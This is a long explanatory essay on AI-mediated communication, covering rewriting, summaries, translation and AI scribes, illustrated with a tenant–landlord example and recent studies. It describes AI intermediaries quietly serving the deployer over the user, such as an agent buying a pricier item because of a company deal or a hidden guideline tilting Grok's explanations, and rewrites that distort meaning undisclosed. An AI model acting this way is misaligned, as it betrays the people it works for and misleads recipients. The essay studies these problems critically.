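# When AI mediates conversations between people: whose interests does the rewrite serve?

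## How AI comes between two people in a conversation

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. The system may finish a sentence in an email, make an angry message more polite, summarize an hour-long meeting in five lines, or translate spoken Spanish into English during a call. The sender is the person whose words go into the system, the recipient is the person who reads or hears the output, and the intermediary is the AI system.

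In an invented exchange, a tenant writes to her landlord: "The heating has been off since Friday. I can't keep paying full rent for a cold flat. Can you get someone here tomorrow?" The landlord answers that he will try, but it may be Thursday.

An email program with suggested replies would now offer the tenant a few short answers, one of which might be "Thursday works, thanks!" If she taps it, she sends a message she didn't write, accepts a date the landlord mentioned only as a possibility, and drops the subject of the rent.

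A tone rewrite starts from a draft. If the tenant had pressed a button marked "friendlier" before sending her first message, the landlord might have received: "Just a quick note that the heating has been off since Friday. It would be great if someone could take a look soon!" This version keeps the fault and the date but omits the deadline and the warning about the rent.

Suppose next that the landlord's letting agent reads only an automatic summary of the thread: "Heating broken since Friday; plumber coming Thursday." The landlord wrote only that the plumber "may" come, but the summary presents the visit as definite. A statement's commitment is what it binds the speaker to, and the summary has increased the landlord's commitment without his knowledge.

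Translation requires a different kind of choice. If the landlord reads Spanish, the software must translate "you" as the familiar *tú* or the formal *usted*, a choice the tenant didn't have to make in English, and the message will seem warmer or more distant to the landlord as a result. "I can't keep paying" is harder to translate, because it could mean that she is out of money or that she is starting a rent strike. A translation that amounts to "I am not going to keep paying" chooses the second meaning for her.

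A good system may avoid all of these changes, though the tenant might welcome some of them, since people often want to sound friendlier than they feel. All of them affect fidelity, which is how well the output keeps what the sender meant, including the tone and the strength of the claims.

### The 2020 definition and its limits

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gives the definition that later researchers still cite. It covers any exchange between people, carried by some medium, in which a software agent "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The paper's idea of an agent comes from a standard AI textbook, where it means a system that takes in information and acts to get the best expected outcome, however it reasons. The definition therefore includes spelling correctors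 as well as large language models.

The definition depends heavily on the words "on behalf of". Hancock and colleagues compare the tool's role to that of the agent in economics' principal–agent relationship, in which a principal hands a task to someone who is supposed to act for them. When the tenant uses a rewriting tool, she is its principal, and the landlord is her counterparty, the person on the other side of the conversation. But a company, the deployer, usually supplies the tool and sets its instructions. The definition leaves out the deployer and assumes that the tool serves the communicator. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) uses a looser definition that covers any AI system that takes part in producing or transforming human messages, without specifying on whose behalf. This definition suits cases where people dispute whom the system serves.

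The 2020 definition of AI-mediated communication excludes chatbots that do not communicate on a person's behalf. Hancock and colleagues give Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as examples, because a person who talks to them is not talking to another person through them. By the same reasoning, a tenant who asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator is not engaged in AI-mediated communication, but she would be if she pasted in her landlord's message and asked for a reply to send. The definition also covers a candidate who uses a bot to talk with thousands of voters, because the bot represents the candidate.

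Hancock and colleagues also exclude news feed ranking, email filters and friend suggestions from their definition. These affect who hears whom, but a concept that included them all would, in their view, be too broad to guide research. A summary of a long group discussion is one borderline case. It selects among speakers much as a ranking does, and it fits the definition only because it also replaces their words with new ones.

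### How such systems differ

Hancock and colleagues sort these systems by six dimensions. One is magnitude, the extent of the change, which ranges from a corrected spelling to an entire message. Another is media type, which can be text, audio or video. In *My AI must have been broken*, a later talk on the same research, Naaman includes audio filters that change a speaker's accent. A third is synchronicity, whether the conversation is live or the messages can be read later. This affects checking, because a sender can read over an email before sending it but cannot proofread a translation that the other person is already hearing.

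The optimization goal is whatever the system works towards, such as making the sender seem trustworthy, funny or dominant. Even small interventions have one. Just Not Sorry, a Chrome extension, flagged words such as "sorry" and "I think" in a draft and warned that they could undermine the message. Its makers aimed it at women, and Hancock and colleagues observe that it thereby treated a brasher style as the right way to write. Crystal, another product of that period, advised senders on how a particular recipient wanted to be addressed, using data from the recipient's social media profile for the sender's benefit.

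Autonomy is the freedom the system has to act without supervision. With suggested replies, the sender keeps most of the control because she can use, edit or ignore them. At the highest level of autonomy, the system conducts the conversation itself. Google demonstrated something close to this in 2018 with Duplex, an assistant that telephoned a business to make an appointment. It said "um" and did not reveal that it was a machine. In a 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight. The same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, rising to 52% among people who use AI tools at least daily.

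The last dimension, role orientation, is whom the system serves. In 2020 most tools served the sender. Hancock and colleagues expected recipients to get their own, including software that would claim to detect emotion or lies in someone's speech. They gave Google Translate as an example of a system that serves both sender and recipient.

### Who can see the original

To make the positions easier to compare, we can call the message that goes in *x* and the message that comes out *g*(*x*). If the intermediary changes nothing, *g*(*x*) = *x*. The tenant's blunt message about the heating is *x*, and the friendly version that reaches her landlord is *g*(*x*).

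The tenant, as the sender, reads the friendly version beside her own and decides whether to send it. The landlord receives only *g*(*x*) and usually gets no sign that an *x* ever existed. Hancock and colleagues noted that senders commonly did not disclose the help and that the partner presumably took the message for the sender's own. With suggested replies, the input is the landlord's message and the tenant has no draft of her own, so the output can only be compared with what she would have written unaided.

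When AI helps the recipient instead of the sender, the sender is the one who can't see what the AI changed. Suppose the landlord's inbox summarises the tenant's message. He can open the full text, but reading it takes the time the summary was meant to save. The tenant doesn't know what he read, so if the summary left out her deadline, she may take his silence for indifference. Platforms also offer this kind of help. YouTube has generated summaries of videos from their transcripts, and the social network X has an "Explain this post" button that supplies AI-written context for what another user wrote.

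When the intermediary is in the channel itself, as in live speech translation, the speaker knows the original, *x*, and the listener hears the translation, *g*(*x*). Neither can compare the two unless one of them understands both languages. Some products could partly solve this by showing the source text beside the translation, but that helps only a recipient who can read it. Shared meeting notes are also in the channel, but everyone at the meeting heard the original. People who missed the meeting did not, and they may rely on the notes most.

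In all three positions, the intermediary processes both *x* and *g*(*x*). Unless the model runs entirely on the user's own device, the deployer is therefore the only party technically able to compare the two texts across many conversations.

The same notation works when *x* is a number. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) score each text from 0 (against some proposition) to 1 (in favour of it), and treat the AI system as a function *f* that turns one score into another. The output score minus the input score is the shift the AI introduced, and the average shift over many texts is the directional bias. Their opening example is a cautious post, "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students", which a platform's "improve" button turns into a slogan beginning "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The writer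 was already in favour, and the rewrite dropped "might" and moved the post further in the same direction.

### How a language model produces a rewrite

Most current intermediaries for text use a large language model, a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. To produce a rewrite, the software combines the deployer's instructions (which the user normally does not see), the user's request (such as "make this friendlier") and the original message into one sequence. The model computes the probabilities for the next piece, and the software draws a piece according to them and adds it to the sequence. These steps repeat until the new message is complete.

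The model therefore writes a second text from the beginning, whereas a copy-editor would change a word here and there in the draft. The model tends to reuse the draft's words because the draft is part of its input and the instructions ask for the same meaning, but a "may" survives only if the model produces "may" again. Patterns learned in training can affect every word, and developers train these models on large collections of text and on examples of answers that people rated highly.

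The notation *g*(*x*) is shorthand, because the output depends on the user's request and the deployer's instructions as well as on *x*. The software also draws words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. Tsirtsis and colleagues accounted for this in their experiment by giving nine models human-written texts on contested topics, wording each task in three ways and collecting five outputs for every combination of text and wording. They also put an explicit instruction to preserve the original's voice and meaning where the deployer's instructions would go. The models still introduced directional biases on most topics, so a sensible hidden instruction does not guarantee fidelity.

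A hidden instruction can also shift a model's output. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature from the company's released code and ran it on posts about abortion. Grok, the model behind the feature, supplied context that agreed with the post more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model. A reader who pressed the button would have seen the explanation but not the guideline.

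### How many people use these tools

The best recent figures come from US surveys. In January 2026, the research organisation NORC asked 1,144 adults whether they had ever used AI for each task on a list. Fuqua and Townsend (2026) reported the results in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* In April, YouGov asked 1,082 adult citizens similar questions for *AI Usage* (2026).

| Task, ever done with AI | Fuqua and Townsend, January 2026 | YouGov, April 2026 |
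|---|---|---|
| Improving one's own text | 44% (revise or improve) | 24% (draft or proofread) |
| Writing new text | 40% (a paragraph or more) | 20% (an email to someone) |
| Translating | 37% (into English) | 26% (into another language) |
| Summarising | 34% | 30% |

Differences in wording probably explain some of the gaps between the columns. NORC offered "less often than once a month" as an answer, which may have drawn in people who had tried a tool once or twice, and a paragraph of text is a broader category than an email. Regular use is much lower, with 15% of NORC's respondents revising text with AI at least weekly. The polling firm Verasight found a higher figure in December 2025, with 45% of respondents using AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts (*AI Adoption in 2026*, 2026). The report does not make clear whether that is a share of all adults or only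 of those who use AI.

More Americans are writing with AI. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 51% never do, down from 60% about a year earlier, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Among people who write with AI, YouGov found in April that 45% had used it to reword sentences or phrases and 32% to revise whole documents or messages. Fewer, 14%, had sent entire AI-written documents or messages without editing them, which works out to roughly 6% of all adult citizens.

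Writing made up 24% of all ChatGPT messages and about 40% of those sent for work, according to United Nations University's summary of a 2025 analysis. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they supplied. Some of that text was no doubt homework or fiction, and the figures don't measure how much of it was sent to another person.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) uses a statistical method to estimate how much of the text in several large collections was written with AI help. By late 2024, the share was roughly 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth appeared to have levelled off by then, either because adoption had peaked or because text from newer models was harder to detect.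 YouGov's later figures make a lasting peak seem unlikely, at least among the general public.

User surveys probably understate the reach of these systems. Fuqua and Townsend point out that people may deal with AI without knowing it. Someone who taps a suggested reply, for example, may not think of that as using AI. Recipients are even less able to answer accurately, since they usually can't know whether a message was rewritten.

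## Whose interests a rewrite can serve

Suppose the tenant's heating is still off, and she writes to her landlord again: "The heating has been off for nine days. I will withhold the rent unless you fix it by Friday." She presses "friendlier", and the software offers a version without the deadline, which she likes and sends. The rewrite may have worked against her even though she got what she asked for.

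Her stated wish was a friendlier message, and her satisfaction was the relief she felt on reading it. Her interest is whatever makes her life go better over time, whether or not she asks for it or notices it. Here that is above all a warm flat, and probably also a dated record of her complaint.

An intermediary can do what a user asks and still neglect the interest behind the request. Riedl and Desai (2025) give a shopping example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for and is probably pleased, since she never learns of the cheaper offer, but she paid $25 more than she had to.

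A user's wishes can also conflict openly with her interests. Depending on where the tenant lives, withholding rent may put her in breach of her lease, so a rewrite that dropped her threat to do so might protect her home even if she wanted the threat kept. But a company could defend almost any edit by claiming it is "really" good for the user. Such a claim needs some support, either from what happened to her afterwards or from her agreement once she has seen the change.

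### Five candidates

A rewrite could benefit the tenant, the landlord, or the relationship between them. It could serve the relationship by producing a joint gain, which is an outcome that both prefer to the one they would otherwise have reached. The deployer, which we'll assume is a property-management platform that collects the rent and keeps a percentage, has interests too. So do outsiders, such as the neighbours, who neither write nor read the message but live with its results.

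Each of these invented rewrites suits one candidate best.

| Who gains most | Rewrite | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant (sender) | "The heating has been off for nine days. Please repair it by Friday and confirm the appointment in writing. If it is still off then, I will withhold the rent until it works." | A request for written confirmation; an end point for the withholding | Nothing |
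| Landlord (recipient) | "The heating isn't working. Could you arrange a repair when it suits you? I'll keep paying the rent as usual." | A promise to pay; a free choice of date | The nine days, the deadline and the threat |
| Both (relationship) | "The heating has been off for nine days and I need it working by Friday. I'd much rather sort this out than hold back rent. I can be in any day this week." | A preference for settling; an offer of access | The firm "will" in the threat |
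| Platform (deployer) | "The heating has been off for nine days. I've opened a repair request in the app. Please reply there by Friday so we can keep the rent on schedule." | The app; an assurance about the rent | The threat; Friday is now the deadline for a reply, not a repair |
| Neighbours (outsiders) | "The heating has been off for nine days. Other flats may be cold too, so please check the building's boiler by Friday and tell all of us what you find. Otherwise I will withhold the rent." | The neighbours; a check of the whole building | The demand that her own heating work by Friday |

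The landlord's version helps him as the tenant's counterparty, because he gains time and keeps his rent, but it fails him as a reader by leaving out her warning. If she stops paying on Friday anyway, he will be surprised. A tool that served him as a reader would give him the bare facts, including the threat.

The conciliatory version may well get the boiler repaired soonest, but it contains something the tenant never said and that may be untrue, since she may be out at work all day. A rewrite that benefits both people can also benefit one more than the other. If the landlord repairs the boiler on Friday evening instead of Wednesday because the message sounded relaxed, both avoid a rent dispute, but the tenant has two more cold nights.

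The platform's version is the hardest to object to because it keeps the nine days, mentions Friday and sounds organised. A tenant in a hurry could easily miss that the landlord can now meet the deadline by replying "looking into it".

### Who is better off than with the unassisted message?

One way to tell whom a rewrite serves is to compare what follows from it with what would have followed from the original. In the notation used earlier, *x* is the tenant's own message and *g*(*x*) is the rewrite. If *u* measures how well things turn out for one particular person, the rewrite's value to that person is

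*E*[*u*(*g*(*x*))] − *E*[*u*(*x*)],

where *E* stands for the average over the ways things might go. The average matters because some landlords respond to courtesy and others deal with whoever sounds most urgent, so a single good result proves little. The calculation has to be done separately for each of the five candidates, and often some come out ahead while others lose.

The $450 purchase shows a weakness in this outcome test. A user who would have paid $500 on her own saves $50 by using the disloyal agent, so the agent passes. To detect the further $25 the agent could have saved her, we also have to compare its choice with the best one it could have made for her.

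Call-centre software is a harder case. According to SoftBank (2026), SoftVoice analyses the pitch and intensity of a caller's voice and makes an aggressive tone calmer before the operator hears it, without changing the words. The Japanese company launched the product in February 2026. A rule due that October would require employers to protect staff from harassment by customers, so employers had their own reason to buy it.

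Call-centre operators probably benefit. In SoftBank's tests, the processed voices scored more than 30% lower on an index of perceived anger, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) reports a cut of over 30% in employees' mental burdens, but SoftBank itself gives that figure only for perceived anger and infers the relief from stress.

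The effect on callers is unclear. An operator who doesn't feel attacked may listen better and stay on the line longer. But a tenant on her ninth day without heating may be shouting because her first three calls didn't get it fixed, and the operator can tell from her tone that this isn't a routine complaint. According to Stuff, a technology site that covered the system before its launch, the software leaves in enough anger for operators to recognise that a caller is upset. A SoftBank official told the Japanese press that harassment and legitimate complaints are often hard to tell apart, and recommended removing "just the upsetting element". If the software can't separate them either, it will soften justified anger along with abuse. SoftBank's account includes no figures on whether callers got their problems solved, which the outcome test would need, and no mention of telling callers about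 the change.

### Would the sender endorse the change?

Outcomes take time to appear and are hard to trace to one message. A quicker test is to show the sender both versions side by side, point out the changes, and ask whether she would endorse the rewrite. The tenant would surely reject the landlord's version, which promises that she will keep paying.

Apps for separated parents show both how useful this test is and where it misleads. Some judges order parents to communicate through such apps, according to the University of East Anglia's guide *Co-parenting Apps*, and many of the apps include a tone-checker. In OurFamilyWizard, ToneMeter flags negative language in a draft, and a Writing Assistant offers a rewrite in a considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional tone. The other parent sees nothing until the sender taps send. In its launch statement for the AI version of ToneMeter,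 OurFamilyWizard stressed that parents can accept the rewrite, edit it, or dismiss it and send their own words.

This design builds the endorsement test into the product, though a tap on "accept" is weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems. A parent writing for a judge as much as for her former partner may accept a rewrite because she approves of its milder tone, without noticing that it leaves out the third missed pick-up.

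BestInterest works on the recipient's side. It filters and "neutralizes" emotionally charged messages before the recipient sees them, and the other parent need not use the app or agree to it. Suppose a father writes, "Late again. If she isn't here by six I'm calling my lawyer," and the mother reads a request to bring their daughter by six. He would probably object if he saw the rewrite. If he has been sending forty abusive messages a day, his objection carries little weight, because the software was never presented as acting for him. A tool that fails the endorsement test therefore isn't working for the sender, but that may be proper if the recipient chose it for protection.

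But the filter could also damage the mother's interests. She may need to know about the lawyer, and she may need the abuse as evidence. BestInterest keeps the original messages and exports them unaltered, with timestamps, for use in court, as its founder Sol Kennedy explained on the podcast Kids First Co-Parenting. She can also go back and read what the father wrote, whereas a SoftVoice operator hears only the calmer voice during the call. The daughter, who has the most at stake of any outsider, can't endorse or reject anything.

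Endorsement fails in the opposite direction when the sender approves a change without knowing its purpose. Our tenant might approve the platform's rewrite because opening a repair request in the app sounds like progress. We couldn't infer much from her approval unless she knew how the platform makes money.

### Would the output change if the deployer's stake did?

That suggests a third test, which is to change how the platform charges and see whether its rewrites change, regardless of users' opinions. Suppose the platform charged landlords a flat monthly fee instead of a share of the rent. If its rewrites then began to keep tenants' threats to withhold payment, the platform had been removing those threats because of the old fee.

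AI scribes are the hardest real case for this stake test. A scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks and signs. Doctors have good reason to want one. In a study of 263 clinicians summarised in Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But the note is also a message to whoever pays for the visit. US insurers commonly pay for office visits by level, from 1 for the simplest to 5 for the most complex, and the note has to justify the level billed.

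The best evidence on billing comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared changes in billing over the same period for 698 physicians who adopted a scribe and 867 who didn't, all at one Californian health system. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, the points Medicare uses to calculate payment, which comes to about $3,044 a year per physician. Part of the increase reflects extra work, because adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. However, physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and the study could not distinguish more accurate billing from upcoding (billing for a more complex visit than took place).

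Other estimates are larger but rest on weaker evidence. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system where established patients' Level 5 visits rose by 5% and Level 4 visits by 7%, bringing in $1,004 more per provider each month. That is about four times the Californian estimate, but the study is hosted by Suki, the company that sells the scribe. Trilliant Health found that the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six health systems it examined between 2018 and 2024, by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. However, Trilliant's analysis had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, before scribes were common.

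The organisations arguing over the totals all have money at stake. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a study from the insurers' side, by Blue Cross Blue Shield, that put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, a figure that covers coding software generally, not only scribes. The American Hospital Association had already dismissed such claims as unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), pointing to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system.

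Higher bills may also be more accurate. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes or understate how hard a decision was. A scribe that records these things serves the doctor, the vendor and possibly the patient, so we can't tell from the rise in billing alone whose interest is shaping the note.

The stake test could help here because payment rules differ. Under fee-for-service, as Dai and colleagues explain, a fuller account of the visit supports billing at a higher level, and the money goes to the clinic. Under Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans a sum per member, extra diagnoses raise the plan's income, and the clinic benefits only if its contract shares the gain. A researcher could therefore give a scribe the same recording under each arrangement. If the fee-for-service note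 emphasized the difficulty of the decision and the Medicare Advantage note listed more chronic illnesses, the payment rules would be shaping the record. Holmgren and colleagues compared physicians with and without scribes, which doesn't test the effect of payment rules.

Even a positive result would show influence but wouldn't prove either note false, since both could be true. Checking them requires the recording, and the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. It considers the effect on total health spending uncertain, but expects insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers to bear any increase. PHTI adds a group that takes no part in the recorded conversations. Clinics without scribes, often small and rural, lose income when insurers respond to AI-assisted billing by cutting payments across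 the board.

### How a deployer's interest gets in

A rewrite can protect a company's revenue without being explicitly instructed to, but the most direct way for the company to arrange this is through the system prompt, the hidden instructions it gives the assistant. Riedl and Desai point to OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, which by their reading placed the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. In one example from those rules, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own instead. Riedl and Desai accept this when the assistant represents the seller. If a company gave similar instructions to an assistant it offered to shoppers, the assistant would be working at least partly for the company, and the shopper would have no way of knowing. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty.

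They argue from hypothetical examples about what could happen, but the hidden guideline that tilted Grok's explanations on X shows that the mechanism is real. Such an instruction can sound harmless. "Keep messages constructive and direct repair requests to the app" would be enough to produce the platform's version of the tenant's message, even if the employee who wrote the instruction was thinking only of politeness.

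Training leaves even less evidence of whose interests a rewrite serves. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its scores to make the first model more likely to produce the kinds of answer people rate highly. OurFamilyWizard (2025) says that it fine-tunes its AI on real co-parenting situations, "informed by actual user feedback". Such feedback mostly records satisfaction at the moment of reading. The person who asked for the rewrite can give it, but the recipient usually can't, and few people return three weeks later to report that the message didn't get their boiler fixed. A company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to train for approval, because satisfied users keep subscribing. Training can therefore favour agreeable wording even when every hidden instruction is harmless, and a stake test that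 only swaps the instructions would miss this effect.

Defaults take effect when people don't bother to change them. Hancock and colleagues cite a study in which suggested replies leaned heavily towards the positive ("sounds great!"), and they argue that suggestions can influence a person's wording even when she uses none of them. A tenant who sees three cheerful replies has to type her own to refuse. In medicine, the default may be that each listed diagnosis enters the record unless the doctor removes it. Dai and colleagues want clinics to switch off automatic acceptance and make doctors review each diagnosis and billing item.

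A company tends to keep the version of its product that does best on whatever it measures. SoftBank reported on perceived anger and handling time, so SoftVoice could have scored well on both by calming callers without solving their problems. Scribe vendors advertise higher revenue. Axios found a case study on the website of Abridge, a leading scribe company, that credited "more accurate documentation" with higher revenues at one health system. Dai and colleagues quote another vendor, Ambience Healthcare, saying that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". An engineer with that kind of target will tend to keep whichever version of the software bills more, without ever deciding to favour the clinic over the patient. Dai and colleagues advise clinicians to judge these products by clinical and operational results and to ignore claims about higher billing levels.

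## What rewriting and translation do to meaning and tone

The tenant's boiler has failed again, and she writes to her landlord: "The boiler failed on Monday. It may be the pump. The firm you sent did a poor job. I want this fixed by Friday." An intermediary can damage each sentence in a different way, because fidelity has four levels.

| Level | What it covers | Original | A version that loses it |
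|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | What happened, to whom, when and how much | "The boiler failed on Monday." | "The boiler failed on Tuesday." |
| Commitment | How firmly the sender stands behind a statement | "It may be the pump." | "It is the pump." |
| Stance | Which side the sender takes, or how she judges something | "The firm you sent did a poor job." | "The firm you sent did a decent job." |
| Speech act and tone | What the sender does by writing, and how bluntly or warmly | "I want this fixed by Friday." | "It would be lovely to have this fixed by Friday." |

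Each altered sentence changes only one of the four levels. A landlord who received all four sentences would look up the wrong day in his records, order a pump, hire the same firm again, and feel no urgency about any of it.

A speech act is what a person does by saying something, such as requesting, threatening or apologising. Tone belongs at the same level because it helps the reader decide which act is meant. The levels overlap. For example, changing "I will withhold the rent" to "I may withhold the rent" lowers the commitment and weakens the threat. They are still worth separating because most studies measure only one or two of them, and a tool can get every fact right but fail at the other levels.

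### Essays that stop taking sides

The best-known evidence on stance comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and asked each to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI. The other 55 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, built into the writing page and could use it however they liked.

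Twelve of the 55 people in the AI group wouldn't let the chatbot generate their essay at all, so the researchers split the group in two before analysing the results. The 28 light users had taken less than 40% of their text from the chatbot, according to their own reports and the chat logs. The other 27 were heavy users.

A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. The paper's introduction describes this as a 70% change in stance, which is easy to misread as 70% of writers abandoning their position. The figure is a relative increase. If the test compared plain proportions, the reported test statistic implies that roughly 42% of essays were neutral without AI and 71% with heavy use. By that estimate, the difference amounts to about eight of the 27 heavy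 users.

It is hard to tell how much of this the chatbot caused. Access to AI was assigned at random, but the heavy users chose to rely on it. Someone with no firm view about money may be more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without would avoid this problem, but the headline result leaves out the light users. The questionnaire before the essay covered AI and writing habits but not money, so there is no record of what the writers believed. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". That is probably true of some essays, but the trial can't show how many.

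The neutrality of the models' own answers is a plausible explanation, though. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models on questions that have no consensus answer and found them fairly neutral when they answered directly. A writer who pastes in the essay question will tend to get a similarly neutral essay, which includes her own view only if she adds it. Light users mostly asked for information or advice and wrote the text themselves, so this explanation fits the finding that their essays resembled those of people without AI.

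The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown the loss.

### Edits to a finished draft

The second part of the study is closer to ordinary rewriting because, like a tone button or a "polish" command, it starts from something a person has already written. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, and each revised their draft after getting comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), so the models' revisions can be compared with the students' own.

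The researchers measured changes in content with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two lists indicates how much the content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into a region where none of the human essays lay. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48 and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

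The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.039 and 0.051 on one embedding scale, while "minimal" edits moved them by between 0.24 and 0.35. The paper presents the second result as a sign that models overstep even when asked for very little, but the "minimal" prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. A human editor would also take that as permission to change a great deal.

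The grammar edits are better evidence, although part of their shift seems to come from the expert's comments that the models were given. On a second embedding scale, the same two models moved the essays by 0.012 and 0.013 when they had only the draft, and by 0.033 and 0.042 when they also had the comments. Those comments dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, and the models seem to have followed them to some extent along with the instruction to fix the grammar.

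An edit can seriously change a text's meaning even when the embedding distance between the two versions is small. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku for a grammar edit, it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit removed "perhaps", which made the student sound more certain. It also swapped the two sides of the comparison, so the sentence now argues against its own conclusion, and added a claim that the tension would last until production costs fell. No grammatical error in the original called for these changes. Embedding distance is poorly suited to catching such a swap because the two versions share a topic and most of their words.

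Abdulhai and colleagues say that conclusions often changed, but they base this on reading examples and give no rate. The rate matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a grammar tool, because one changed conclusion in 86 essays would be a nuisance, while one in five would make the tool unusable for anything important.

More permissive instructions produced subtler losses. Another student raised four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation, so a reader would no longer know that the writer had weighed the other side.

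Models do not make everything neutral. The chatbot essays about money took sides less often, whereas the edited essays about cars shifted towards support for the technology. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that the direction of the shift varied with the topic. The evidence on emotion is mixed too. In the car essays, the models' general revisions increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions changed each by less than 5%. By contrast, when Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue or answer posts about climate change from Twitter and Reddit, the output stayed on topic and toned down negative emotions, often to neutral and sometimes to positive.

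The two results may not conflict. A count of emotional words includes "devastating" and "promising" even when the writer is calm, so it can rise while the anger in a text falls. The tasks also differed, since vivid language is more suitable in an opinion piece than in a reply to a stranger, which calls for tact. A tenant's complaint to her landlord is probably closer to the climate posts, although nobody in that study asked a model to rewrite a message.

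*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about content. Across seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts, models kept the core content when they polished people's writing. The writing did become less varied, with differences in complexity between texts shrinking by 21–50%. But "core content" is a coarse measure. The grammar edit of the student's sentence would probably count as preserving it, because the sentence is still about whether America is ready for self-driving cars and its conclusion is still no.

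In the last part of their work, Abdulhai and colleagues study real peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Pangram's software classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbade such reviews. The researchers took about 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one entirely by AI. The AI reviews' scores averaged 4.43, and the human reviews' scores averaged 4.13. (The abstract reports a difference of a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) The reasons differed more than the scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness, and the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility.

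An author who gets such a review may spend weeks on a concern that no human reviewer had. Still, the comparison can't show that the model distorted what the reviewers meant, because there is no record of what they typed in. Some may have given the model detailed notes, which it then reweighted. Others may never have formed an opinion for it to distort.

### Interpreting a conversation

In translation, the sender usually can't check the output, so more depends on the system getting the commitment and the tone right unaided.

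Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten systems as interpreters between two people with no common language. They took lines from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, favouring lines with features that are hard to translate, such as honorifics. The resulting 5,624 scenarios cover all 12 translation directions between the four languages, and each describes the setting and the speakers' relationship. Seven of the systems were general language models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and three were dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate.

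For every scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 16 on average, in three layers:

- The semantic layer asks whether the names, quantities and statements survive.
- The pragmatic layer asks whether the line still does the same job in the conversation, such as refusing or complaining, and whether it sounds natural.
- The cultural-social layer asks whether the line suits the relationship, with the right honorifics, the right degree of formality and enough care for the other person's dignity.

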